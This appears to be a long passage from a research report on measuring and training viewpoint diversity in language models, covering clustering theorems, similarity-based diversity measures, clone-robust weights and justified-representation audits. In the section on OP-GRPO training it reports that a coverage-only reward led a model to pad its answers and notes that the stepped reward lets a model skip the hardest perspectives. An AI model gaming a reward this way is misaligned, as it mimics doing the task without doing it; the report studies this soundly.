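The theorem concerns how a method behaves across all possible data. It does not imply that all viewpoint lists are equally good or that a particular list is wrong, and it does not show whether two models would swap ranks. It also does not apply to Kialo's list, because people drew those boundaries by reading the arguments.

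A researcher may also have good reason to reject one of the conditions, consistency. Suppose residents who want 0, 1, 2 and 3 hours form one group, and then change their answers to 0.99, 1, 2 and 2.01. They now look like two pairs, but consistency still requires a single group because no distance between them has grown.

Later work avoids the impossibility by changing the conditions. *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (Zadeh and Ben-David, 2009) lets the researcher supply the number of groups and requires only that every partition into that many groups be possible. A simple method that repeatedly joins the two nearest groups then meets all three conditions. *Measures of Clustering Quality* (Ackerman and Ben-David, 2008) applies similar conditions to scores that rate a grouping, and shows that these conditions are compatible. *Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn,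 2018) requires consistency only when the best number of groups stays the same.

These results help researchers choose a method, but none determines how many viewpoints a debate contains. With the first, the researcher still has to choose that number, and the other two depend on a chosen measure of how good a grouping is.

### Training a model on a viewpoint list

A list of viewpoints has more influence when developers use it to train models as well as test them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* does this with OP-GRPO, a method that has a model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

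The training list comes from Value Kaleidoscope, and GPT-4 wrote its values, rights and duties. To find duplicates, the researchers used software to flag pairs of items with similar wording, then had a language model vote three times on whether each pair meant the same thing. At least one item was redundant in 16,123 of 31,028 situations, or 52 per cent. After the researchers removed duplicates and added new items to short lists, the share of situations with no redundancy rose from 48.0 to 90.8 per cent.

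The reward gives up to 1.5 points for covering the listed perspectives, another 0.3 for perspectives that differ from one another, and up to 0.2 for following the required format. To calculate coverage, a similarity model pairs each perspective in the answer with at most one on the list, and accepts the pair if their similarity is at least 0.70. The researchers chose this threshold because it gave the most accurate matches on paraphrases they had written. Before they retrained the similarity model, the best threshold was 0.78, which shows that the same cut-off can mean different things in two versions of a model.

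Coverage earns points in steps.

| Coverage | Reward | Matches needed, list of 5 | Matches needed, list of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, below 20% | 0.3 | – | 1 |
| 20% to below 40% | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 40% to below 60% | 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| 60% to below 80% | 1.2 | 3 | 6 |
| 80% or more | 1.5 | 4 | 8 |

The length of the list therefore changes the reward the model learns from. On a list of five, every match up to the fourth raises the reward, but on a list of ten, the third match adds nothing unless the model also finds a fourth. A model can also leave out 20% of either list without losing points for coverage, and the omitted items may well be the hardest to express.

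Rewarding coverage alone also encouraged padding. Without the reward for distinct perspectives, one model's answers kept getting longer during training, but its coverage was no better than with that reward.

The gains were large on situations from the same cleaned dataset. The table compares these scores, which measure how strongly an answer supports the listed perspectives, with coverage on OvertonBench, where the viewpoints come from people's votes. "Prompted" models were told to discuss several perspectives but had no OP-GRPO training.

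| Model | Training list's own test | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained | 43.9 | 0.342 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
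| Qwen2.5 1.5B, prompted | 24.1 | 0.295 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 21.2 | 0.394 |

Part of the improvement carries over to OvertonBench, where all four trained models scored 8 to 27 per cent higher than their prompted versions, so they had learned more than the wording of one list. On the list's own test, however, the gains were 72 to 115 per cent. The two tests use different scales, so this comparison is rough, but the rankings also change. All four trained models beat GPT-5.4 on the list's own test, but none did on OvertonBench, where the trained Qwen2.5 3B fell from second place to seventh, behind GPT-OSS and Modular Pluralism.

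The researchers checked the first result with two other scoring models and with prompts in Chinese. The trained models still scored higher than the prompted versions tested, but these checks used the same kind of list, so they don't show whether the result would hold with different viewpoints.

For OvertonBench, the researchers rewrote the prompt for the judge model that predicts participants' ratings. The original prompt asked whether the whole answer represented the person's view, which they thought would favour answers that took one side. Their version asks whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. The scores are therefore not comparable with those on the public leaderboard. The new prompt also suits models trained to list perspectives, though GPT-5.4 still came first.

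The answers show the influence of the training list. A trained model, asked about playing video games when there is no work to do, listed ten perspectives, including autonomy, a right to leisure and a right to privacy. It used all three to defend people's freedom to spend their spare time as they like. The researchers had wanted the model to move beyond Value Kaleidoscope's division into values, rights and duties, but its answer still followed that order.

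## Measures that use similarity between views

Software that extracts viewpoints from text has to decide whether two claims express the same view, and the boundary is often unclear. Some measures avoid this yes-or-no decision by using a degree of similarity, usually from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For example, a proposal to ban cars on weekends and a proposal to ban cars with exemptions for residents might have a similarity of 0.6.

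### Diversity among similar types

In 2012 Leinster and Christina Cobbold published a family of diversity measures for ecology that take similarity into account. The order-2 version, which corresponds to the effective number used so far, is

D = 1 / Σ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ.

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of types i and j, and Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between them. The sum runs over every pair, including each type paired with itself, and equals the average similarity of two answers drawn at random. A researcher can therefore estimate D without a list of types by drawing random pairs of answers, rating each pair's similarity and dividing 1 by the average rating.

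If each type has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to all the others, the formula gives the ordinary effective number. Counting by category therefore makes an extreme assumption about similarity, that different categories have nothing in common. Leinster shows that this assumption can overestimate diversity but never underestimate it.

Two properties make the measure less sensitive to where a researcher draws the boundaries between types. Merging two identical types and adding their shares leaves D unchanged. A small change in the similarities causes only a small change in D, so merging two nearly identical types has little effect.

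Leinster illustrates this with three unrelated species that make up 10, 30 and 60 per cent of a community. Biologists then reclassify the largest as two species with 30 per cent each. The ordinary effective number rises from 2.17 to 3.57, although the animals have not changed. If the two new species have a similarity of 0.9, D rises only to 2.26.

Accounting for similarity can also reverse a ranking, as it does for butterfly counts from a rainforest in Ecuador. The canopy is more diverse than the vegetation below it by the ordinary effective number (3.68 against 3.21), but 72 per cent of the canopy butterflies belong to three species of one genus. Giving species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5 reduces the canopy's score to 2.43 and the lower level's to 2.84. Any within-genus similarity above about 0.2 reverses the order for these counts.

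### The two models again

The same calculation applies to the two models that answered questions about cars in the city centre. Model A gives each of the three bans as often as it gives current access, while model B splits its answers between the full ban and current access. Suppose the three bans have a similarity of s to one another and 0 to current access.

Two random answers from A can combine in 16 equally likely ways. In four of them the positions are the same and the similarity is 1. In six they are different bans and the similarity is s, and in the other six one answer is a ban and the other is current access. The average similarity is (4 + 6s)/16, so A scores

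D = 16/(4 + 6s).

B scores 2 whatever the value of s. A scores 4 when s is 0, as it did on the list of four positions, and 1.6 when s is 1, as it did after the three bans were merged. A scores higher than B when s is below 2/3, so two researchers who disagreed about whether to use four categories or two now disagree about the value of s.

Other similarities can be disputed too. A ban with exemptions lets some residents keep driving in, so a researcher might give it a similarity of 0.4 to current access. A then leads only if s is below 0.53. Four positions have six pairwise similarities, and the example is simple only because it sets three of them equal and the other three to zero.

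The scores also depend on how distance is converted to similarity. Leinster often uses Z = e^(−d), where d is the distance between two types, and notes that the constant e is arbitrary. If the bans are 0.3 apart, s is 0.74 and A scores 1.90, less than B. Doubling all the distances lowers s to 0.55 and raises A's score to 2.19. Researchers could agree on the relative distances between all the positions and still rank the models differently because they chose different units.

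### The Vendi Score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduces a related measure for collections of items such as texts or images, and machine learning researchers often use it. The measure needs no labels or human reference, but the user must supply a way to calculate the similarity of any two items.

For n texts, the method puts all the similarities in an n × n table and divides every entry by n. It then finds the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and work like the shares of separate types. The score is

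VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

Ten texts with nothing in common give ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and a score of 10, while ten identical texts give one eigenvalue of 1 and a score of 1.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of scores with an order q, like diversity measures in ecology. It recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, so that rare items count, and an infinite order for detecting duplicates.

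The choice of measure changes how similar the bans can be before model A loses its lead.

| Measure | A leads when s is below |
|---|---|
| Leinster–Cobbold, order 0 | 1.00 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, order 1 | 0.76 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, order 2 | 0.67 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, infinite order | 0.50 |
| Vendi Score, order 1 (the original) | 0.95 |
| Vendi Score, order 2 | 0.82 |

The Vendi thresholds are higher because Vendi Scores give less weight to moderate similarities. At order 2, for example, the Vendi Score depends on the average squared similarity, so a similarity of 0.8 counts as 0.64. If residents agreed that s was 0.8, A would lead on both Vendi Scores, but B would lead on the Leinster–Cobbold measure of order 1 or higher.

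*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) describes cases in which both kinds of measure give odd results. In one, three items lie on a circle and one moves further from the other two. The Vendi Score falls from 1.941 to 1.916, although the items have become less alike.

In another case, the middle of three items is closer to one end than the other. Replacing it with a copy of the closer end raises the order-2 Leinster–Cobbold score from 1.53 to 1.70. This could matter for political answers. A compromise resembles both sides, so a model could score higher by dropping it and repeating one side's position.

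Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose that a diversity measure should rise when items move apart, give a higher score for adding any new item than for adding a duplicate, and change smoothly. None of the existing measures they reviewed meets all three requirements. They construct two that do, but both are NP-hard to compute, which makes them impractical for large collections.

### Weights that resist duplicates

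A coverage score needs something else, a weight for each viewpoint on the list, and equal weights favour viewpoints that are listed more than once. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, look for weights that resist this. They have in mind benchmarks with overlapping tasks and voting advice applications with overlapping questions, but the same method could apply to viewpoints. The user places the items in a space where similar ones lie close together, and the weights must meet five conditions:

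- Every item has some weight.
- Items in symmetrical positions have equal weights.
- Near-duplicates have nearly equal weights.
- Moving the items slightly changes their weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-duplicate hardly affects items far away from it.

A stricter rule would require an item and its near-duplicates to share the weight the item had alone. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that this conflicts with the second and third conditions. Suppose one viewpoint stands alone and three others nearly coincide, so that each side gets half the weight. If the three are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as one viewpoint under the stricter rule. The third then gets 1/4 and the other two get 1/8 each, however close together all three are.

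Their own method draws a ball of fixed radius around each item. Each point inside a ball has one unit of weight, which is split equally among the items whose balls contain it, so near-duplicates share most of their weight. They prove that the resulting weights meet all five conditions in Euclidean space. The number of steps in an exact calculation could double with each new item, so they estimate the weights from random points. The number of points needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the square of the number of items.

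*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the idea to any distance that is the same in both directions and for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Its simplest method links all items that are within a given radius of each other. Items that are linked to each other and to exactly the same other items form a group. Each group receives an equal share of the weight, which is divided equally among its members. The method then averages each item's weight over all radii up to a maximum chosen by the user. A computer can calculate these averages exactly in a reasonable time.

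Suppose a list contains four proposals for the city centre, which would close it to cars for 0, 40, 41 or 42 hours a week. At any radius below 2 hours, the method finds four groups and gives the 0-hour proposal a weight of 1/4. From 2 hours upwards, the three closures form one group and the 0-hour proposal gets 1/2. If the maximum radius is 10 hours, its average weight is

0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.45.

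An answer that covers only the three closures has a coverage of 0.75 with equal weights and 0.55 with these weights. With a maximum radius of 4 hours, it scores 0.63. The score therefore still depends on the user's choices of distance and maximum radius, though adding a closure of 41.5 hours would hardly change it.

Berriaud and colleagues are mainly concerned with campaigns that flood social media with variations of one message. They prove that such a campaign can gain only a limited share of a feed, however many variations it posts. In a small simulation, an attacker added 20 variations of a post. The campaign took up nearly half the feed with equal weights, but only about as much as a few independent posts with the new weights.

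The method also reduced the weight of six similar posts by independent users, because it cannot distinguish real agreement from copying. That distinction may not matter for covering distinct viewpoints, but it matters for any claim about how much support a view has. Justified representation, a requirement from voting theory, instead bases a group's claim to representation on its size.

The weights can also be hard to explain, because removing one viewpoint can lower the weight of another. Berriaud and colleagues prove that this sometimes happens under every weighting of linked items that meets their conditions. Suppose the list has the closures of 40, 41 and 42 hours and two unrelated proposals, and the radius is 1.5 hours. All five proposals have different links, so each gets 1/5. Without the 42-hour closure, the other two closures have the same links, so they become a group and each gets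 1/6.

Near-duplicates also cause problems when developers train models on human preferences. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study the stage where people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm learns a score for each answer. The standard algorithm ranks answers by how often they win on average, so adding copies of one answer can change the scores of the rest. They prove that giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours makes the result robust to such copies. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that those weights can jump when two answers become identical.

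### Coverage without a list

In their coverage test, Yang and colleagues replaced the list of viewpoints with a radius around each human text. They measured distances with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They tested five open-weight models on three tasks: finding uses for a rope, naming ten unrelated nouns, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction.

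To set the radius, the researchers measured the distance from each human text to its 15th nearest neighbour and took a chosen percentile of these distances. The table shows the models' average coverage as a fraction of the human level.

| Radius | Rope uses | Unrelated nouns | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.205 | 0.273 | 0.355 |
| 50th percentile | 0.396 | 0.432 | 0.527 |
| 75th percentile | 0.595 | 0.627 | 0.700 |
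| 90th percentile | 0.758 | 0.819 | 0.822 |

Even at the widest radius, the models remain below the human level on all three tasks, but on rope uses they reach three quarters of that level instead of a fifth.

Changing the embedding model had a smaller effect. Across the three tested, the average for rope uses at the middle radius ranged from 0.336 to 0.396. Every model stayed below the human level on all three tasks at every tested setting.

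The method also counts each human text once, so an idea that 50 people had counts 50 times. In an example from the paper, a model's suggestion to "lasso cattle" covers two people's answers, one about cattle and one about "cows and steer". The score is therefore closer to weighted coverage than to a count of distinct ideas, and a model can score well by finding the popular ones.

Two people and two language models checked 600 pairs of texts to see whether closeness matched similarity. For rope uses, they judged the proposed use clearly similar in 77 per cent of the covered pairs and 23 per cent of the uncovered ones. For fan fiction, only 32 per cent of the covered pairs had clearly similar events, so a small distance between two stories often reflects something other than the plot. The tasks were creative, and results might differ for arguments about policy.

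### Similar in what respect?

Replacing categories with similarities would make a test neutral only if there were a neutral way to measure similarity. Counting shared properties is not such a way, as Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 with what is now called the ugly duckling theorem. If every possible property counts equally, any two different things share the same number of properties, so a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

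Three positions on cars show why. A property can apply to any combination of the full ban, the weekend ban and current access, so there are eight possible properties. Only the full ban and the weekend ban restrict cars. Only the full ban and current access apply the same rule every day. Only the weekend ban and current access let cars in on weekdays. Each pair also shares the one property that applies to all three positions, so every pair shares two properties. By the same argument, any two positions in a list of n share 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

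To call the two bans more similar, someone has to decide that restricting cars matters more than having the same rule every day. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that comparisons depend on which properties people select and how much weight they give them, and that both can vary enormously with context. A shopkeeper who trades only on weekdays may see little difference between a weekend ban and current access, while a clean-air campaigner may consider the weekend ban closer to a full ban.

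Watanabe's theorem does not imply that all similarity judgements are equally good, because it gives contrived properties the same weight as ordinary ones, and people do not. Nearly everyone would agree that blue is more like purple than like yellow, even though one could invent any number of properties that blue shares with yellow but not with purple. Most people would also say that a 41-hour ban is closer to a 42-hour ban than to no ban. Cases such as the weekend ban are harder, because people have good reasons to compare the same policies in different ways.

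Researchers make this choice when they pick an embedding model. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding designed to capture meaning, the Vendi Scores were close, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for the models. With one designed to capture style, they were 3.3 and 1.57, so the human essays were about twice as diverse. Because the two embeddings have different scales, scores are comparable only within each one. Whether language models write much less varied essays than people therefore depends on whether variety is measured in meaning or style.

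Two embeddings with the same purpose can also give different results. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) tested 21 diversity measures on the same texts with several embedding models. Differences between models meant to capture meaning sometimes affected how the measures behaved and ranked. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared three such models and reported that one deviated slightly more than the others, mainly on diversity.

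In the fan fiction task, Yang and colleagues examined whether models whose stories differed more from one another also covered more human stories. The correlation was 0.35, 0.65 or 0.78, depending on the embedding. There were only ten combinations of model and setting, so part of this spread could be due to chance. Models covered less than people did with all three embeddings, so a large difference between models and people may depend less on the choice of embedding than a detailed ranking does.

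A particular risk with political views is that an embedding reflects the topic more than the position. "Close the centre to cars" and "Don't close the centre to cars" share nearly all their words. Suppose an embedding gives every pair of the four positions on cars a similarity of 0.8 because all of them concern traffic. Model A then scores 1.18 and model B 1.11 on the order-2 Leinster–Cobbold measure. A would score higher than B at any common similarity below 1, so the score would no longer reflect that three of A's four positions are on the same side.

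### Asking people and varying the scale

Defenders of similarity measures can accept that there is no neutral scale. Leinster finds it useful that different definitions of similarity can give opposite results. An ecosystem might become more diverse genetically but less diverse in physical form, and a biologist would want to know both. He also argues that having to state the similarities makes a researcher's assumptions visible, whereas a list of categories hides them.

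The similarities can also come from people. Leinster shows that choosing a similarity between two types is equivalent to deciding how diverse an equal mixture of them would be. A researcher could ask residents how many distinct views a model expresses if half its answers support a weekend ban and half a ban with exemptions, on a scale from 1 to 2. If they say d, the similarity is

s = 2/d − 1.

An answer of 1.5 gives a similarity of 0.33, and the conversion is the same for every order q. In the two-model example, A leads at order 2 if the answer is above 1.2. If different groups of residents gave average answers between 1.3 and 1.6, A would lead whichever group the researcher chose. If the averages ranged from 1.1 to 1.4, the ranking would depend on the group chosen.

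Researchers who use embeddings can vary the scale in a similar way. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes the choice among millions of embedding models as a selection problem. It therefore specified a set of measures in advance, some comparing word sequences and others using embeddings to compare meaning or style. This guards against selective reporting, although researchers still have to choose which measures to include.

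People can also disagree about how similar two answers are. The four judges in the audit by Yang and colleagues agreed only moderately, at 0.49 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Similarity between political views may be harder to judge than similarity between uses for a rope. Supporters of a policy may also see important differences between versions that look the same to opponents. The researcher must therefore choose whose judgements to use, just as a survey researcher chooses a human reference.

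The ratings may not suit every method either. People might rate a compromise as very close to both sides but the two sides as very far apart. The Leinster–Cobbold formula can use such ratings, but the clone-robust weights can't, because they require the distance between the two sides to be no greater than the sum of their distances from the compromise.

Collecting the ratings also takes work. A survey could cover the 15 pairs formed by six viewpoints on gun control, but the 78 or so claims that DOCKET found for a typical US regulation form about 3,000 pairs. A practical compromise would be to have people rate a sample of the pairs, then use the embedding that best matches their ratings to score the rest.

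## Measures that check many groupings at once

Similarity measures replace the list of viewpoints with a scale of similarity, but someone still has to set that scale. Other methods avoid relying on any single grouping by searching many possible groups of people, or many versions of the same test, for cases where the result doesn't hold.

### Justified representation

The best-developed of these methods comes from the theory of elections. In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) consider elections in which each voter approves any number of candidates and k candidates win. The same method applies to a consultation in which participants approve or reject one another's statements and an organiser chooses k statements to publish. With n participants, the choice satisfies justified representation if, in every group of at least n/k participants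 who all approve the same statement, at least one member approves a chosen statement.

Suppose 100 residents vote on statements about the city centre and the council will publish five. The quota is 100/5 = 20. If 20 residents all approve "close the centre at weekends" and none of them approves any published statement, the council's choice fails. If only 18 residents are in that position, it passes. The calculation uses only the votes, so a researcher could call the 20 residents "moderates", merge them with supporters of a full ban or split them by age without changing the result. Adding a copy of their statement to the ballot makes no difference either, because the same 20 people approve it.

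A hundred people can form more than 10²⁰ groups of 20, but the organiser doesn't need to check each group. For each unpublished statement, the organiser counts the people who approve it but approve none of the published ones. The choice of published statements passes if every count is below 20.

Publishing the five most popular statements can fail this check. If 60 residents approve one set of five statements and the other 40 approve a different five, the larger group's statements fill all five places. Aziz and colleagues prove that some set of five always passes. The organiser can find one by picking the statement with the most supporters, setting those supporters aside, and repeating with the residents who remain. Suppose that after five picks, 20 residents were left who all approved the same unpublished statement. That statement had at least 20 supporters at every step, so each pick must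 have had at least 20 too. The five picks would then have removed all 100 residents, so those 20 could not have been left.

The result now depends on the number of statements, as it did before on the length of the viewpoint list. With six statements, the quota falls to 16.7 and the group of 18 gains protection, while with two it rises to 50. A long answer therefore has to satisfy smaller groups than a short one. Even for a fixed k, there is more than one standard quota. Aziz and colleagues note that their proofs also work with the slightly smaller Droop quota, which is 17 in this example and would protect the group of 18.

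The wording of the statements can also affect the result, although splitting a category of people does not. Suppose the ballot offers "close the centre on Saturdays" and "close the centre on Sundays" instead of a weekend closure. If ten of the 20 residents approve only the first and the other ten approve only the second, the 20 no longer share a statement and lose their protection.

The basic condition is also weak. One satisfied member is enough for a whole group to count as represented, and groups that are too small can be ignored. If the 100 residents fall into five groups of 19 and one of five, each with its own favourite statement, no group is large enough to qualify, so the council could publish five statements that nobody approves and still pass. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this possibility but cites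 earlier research in which the usual algorithms did not produce such results.

### Auditing a model's answer

A pluralism test could apply the same condition to a model's answer. OvertonBench already has the data for this, since its participants voted on statements and rated the answers. The researcher would have to choose k, for instance by counting the points an answer makes. Suppose k is 5 and, for simplicity, that members of covered groups feel represented and nobody else does.

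Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer on gay conversion left out 11 of 61 people. That is below the quota of 12.2, so the answer passes whatever those 11 think, although its coverage was only 0.154. On Russia as an ally, the answers from Claude and Llama 4 Maverick both had a coverage of 0.5, but Claude's left out 55 of 59 people and Llama's left out eight. The quota is 11.8, so Llama's answer passes, while Claude's fails if any 12 of the 55 approve the same statement.

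Viewpoints with a single holder no longer decide the result, but the choice of k can. Raising k to 6 lowers the quota on gay conversion to 10.2, and Claude's answer would then fail if all 11 people it left out shared a statement. This is unlikely because the software put each of them in a separate group.

### Ranking comments

Revel and colleagues tried justified representation on ten questions about campus protests. The answers came from two sessions, each with about 300 participants, on Remesh, a platform where people write comments and vote on other people's. For each question, the researchers used three different rules to choose eight comments, first without requiring justified representation and then requiring it.

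| Rule for choosing comments | Questions that met the condition unaided | People with no comment they approved | The same, with the condition required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% |
| Software rating of tone and reasoning | 10 of 10 | 4% | 2% |

A fixed list of groups can miss other like-minded groups. The second rule favours comments that all three political groups like, yet on half the questions it left out a like-minded group of at least an eighth of the participants. Requiring justified representation reduced the number of people left out, without using anyone's political label. Without the requirement, the chosen comments' total score was on average only 5 to 6 per cent higher under the first two rules and 18 per cent higher under the third.

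These groups depend partly on votes predicted by software. Each participant voted on only a few comments, so Remesh predicted the other votes, and the researchers counted any predicted probability of approval above one half as approval. They suspect that using predictions may help explain the third rule's success, because the predictions may favour longer comments, which the software that judges tone also rates higher.

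On all ten questions, one or two popular comments were enough to satisfy the condition, so any comments could fill the other six or seven places. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, point out that this leaves about 75 per cent of the selection with no guarantee of representation.

### Stronger conditions

One way to close this gap is to give larger groups more places. Under extended justified representation, which Aziz and colleagues also define, if 40 residents all approve the same two statements, at least one of them must approve two or more of the five published statements. In general, if a group is at least ℓ times the quota and its members all approve the same ℓ statements, at least one member must approve ℓ or more of the published statements.

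Balanced justified representation, proposed by Fish and colleagues, instead limits how many people one statement can represent by dividing the participants as evenly as possible among the chosen statements. In any group that reaches the quota and whose members all approve the same statement, at least one member must approve the statement they were assigned.

Suppose 80 residents approve statements A1 to A4 and the other 20 approve B1 to B4. Publishing A1 and all four B statements satisfies the basic condition, because everyone approves at least one of them, but it gives the 80 residents only one of the five statements. If 20 residents are assigned to each statement, at least 60 supporters of the A statements get a statement they reject, so the selection fails the balanced condition. Publishing all four A statements and one B statement satisfies the balanced condition.

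A pass-or-fail result can hide large differences in influence. In *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026) note that yes-or-no conditions may not distinguish well between choices in practice, and propose measuring each voter's influence. They treat each chosen statement as one unit of influence, divided among its supporters. Their simplest version divides it equally. If A1 and four B statements are chosen, each A supporter gets 1/80 of a unit and each B supporter gets 4/20, or 16 times as much. The researchers prefer a more elaborate rule that also accounts for influence voters have not used.

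Hafid and colleagues compared several ways of choosing opinions on six Remesh questions about protests. No method did best on every criterion. Methods based on justified representation left fewer people out when choosing only two or three opinions, but when choosing more, a method designed purely for diversity sometimes did better. Choosing opinions with support across political groups produced the most consensus.

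Their own method adds a preference for varied opinions to the balanced condition and gave the best compromise for small selections. To avoid near-duplicates, however, it needs a threshold for how differently people must vote on two opinions before the opinions count as distinct, which brings back a choice the basic condition had removed.

### Questions and summaries in deliberation

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) audited 12 sessions of deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public discusses an issue and puts questions to experts. The sessions covered US electoral reform, AI chatbots and AI agents. Participants proposed 48 to 293 questions per session, and moderators chose 7 to 11 of them.

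Nobody had voted on the questions, so the researchers used an embedding model to estimate how similar each one was to a participant's own question. Similarity is a matter of degree, so deciding whether a participant supports a question would normally require a cut-off. The audit checks every cut-off instead. A group has a valid objection if, at some cut-off, all its members support the same omitted question and none supports any of the chosen questions.

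The score is the size of the largest group with such an objection, divided by n/k. A score below 1 satisfies justified representation.

| Source of the questions | Average score | Sessions below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (average of 100 tries) | 1.25 | 0 of 12 |
| Moderators | 1.10 | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-4o (average of 100 tries) | 0.82 | 9 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 tries | 0.44 | 12 of 12 |
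| Participants' questions, chosen to minimise the score | 0.37 | 12 of 12 |

In the worst case, the largest group with an objection to the moderators' choice had about 60 members, when 27 would have been enough. Judging by the published scores, the same six sessions would fail under the Droop quota, so the finding that half the moderators' choices failed holds under either quota.

De and colleagues conclude that questions written by the language model consistently beat the human process. The average scores support a slightly weaker claim, because the moderators did better than a typical GPT-4o set in two of the 12 sessions. The best of 100 sets also has an advantage, because the researchers selected it using the same score they reported.

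The results depend on the embedding too, although questions chosen to score well with one embedding also scored well with the others the researchers tried. This does not show that participants would have felt represented. De and colleagues suggest asking participants directly in future sessions.

A summary can pass such an audit and still omit minorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used 3,000 written opinions on ten questions to test summaries by 18 language models, and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. If a summary makes ten points, justified representation does not protect a view held by 8 per cent of participants. An organiser who wants to protect smaller minorities has to ask for more points or set a lower quota.

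### Clusters with a fair share of centres

The same idea can guide software that groups opinions. *Check, Please* (He, Vollen and Elkind, 2026) examines proportionally representative clustering, which places people in a space and chooses k centres from a list of candidates. If at least n/k people all lie within some distance of the same candidate, a chosen centre must lie within that distance of at least one of those people. A group twice as large, with two such candidates, is entitled to two centres nearby, and so on. The rule applies at every distance, so nobody has to choose a radius.

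Proportional clustering differs from k-means, the method that OvertonBench adapted from Polis. Suppose 49 residents want to close the centre for 0 hours a week, 49 want 5 hours, one wants 100 and one wants 160. With three cluster centres, k-means minimises the squared distances by grouping the first 98 residents at 2.5 hours and giving the last two a cluster each. If the candidates are the residents' own answers, proportional clustering must choose 0 and 5, because each has 49 supporters, more than the quota of 33.3, and only the third cluster centre can vary.

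He and colleagues prove that checking whether an existing set of centres meets the full condition is coNP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. They offer a faster check that considers only the tightest groups around each unchosen candidate. Any set that passes meets a looser version of the full condition, in which chosen centres may lie up to three times as far away.

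*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests this kind of clustering as a way to discover the sides of an issue instead of assuming them. Clustering would suit the paper's PARETO study in one respect, because the several similar centres that a popular position might receive would do little harm. PARETO looks at the gap in approval between sides, and two groups with the same approval add no new gap.

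The researchers would still have to choose the number of centres. With two centres, the guarantee covers only positions that about half the population holds, and covering a position held by 10 per cent requires ten centres. They would also need participants to react to more statements, because PARETO offers only two positions per issue.

### Who votes, and on what

Justified representation and its variants all start from information about which people support which statements. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call this information a "will matrix" and argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure. Polling relies on the assumption that a good sample is a small version of the public, and the organisers of a consultation usually need the same assumption to draw conclusions about people who did not take part.

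Changing who takes part can also change which groups qualify for representation. If the council invites 20 commuters to join the 100 residents, the quota for five statements rises from 20 people to 24. The 20 supporters of a weekend closure then lose their protection unless at least four commuters agree with them. Revel and colleagues raise the same problem for social media, where it is unclear whether to count all of a platform's users or only those who saw a post.

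People also need something to approve. A view that nobody put into words cannot produce a violation, however many participants would have supported it.

### Subgroup auditing

Other methods start from recorded attributes such as age and sex. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), a study of automated decisions, explains that checking these attributes one at a time can hide disparities between groups defined by combinations of them. The same applies to pluralism. The invented figures below show the share of residents who feel that a model's answer represents them, with equal numbers in each of the four groups.

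| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car owners | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| No car | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| All residents | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The answer looks equally representative of drivers and non-drivers, and of younger and older people. The gap appears only in the combinations. Subgroup auditing looks for such cases by checking every group that a chosen set of rules can define, such as "younger and without a car". For each group it calculates

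size-weighted gap = group's share of the population × |group's result − overall result|.

The audit passes if no group's weighted gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance. Younger people without a car have a weighted gap of 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, so the audit fails at a tolerance of 0.05. A group that makes up 2 per cent of residents stays within that tolerance even with a gap of 50 points, because its weighted gap is 0.01. The tolerance therefore limits how small a group the audit can protect, much as k does in justified representation.

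The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. OpinionQA's regions, sexes, age bands and education levels form 192 cells, or 525 groups when those that ignore one or more attributes are also counted. If a researcher tested each group separately at the usual 5 per cent level, about 26 would show a significant gap by chance even if the model treated everyone alike.

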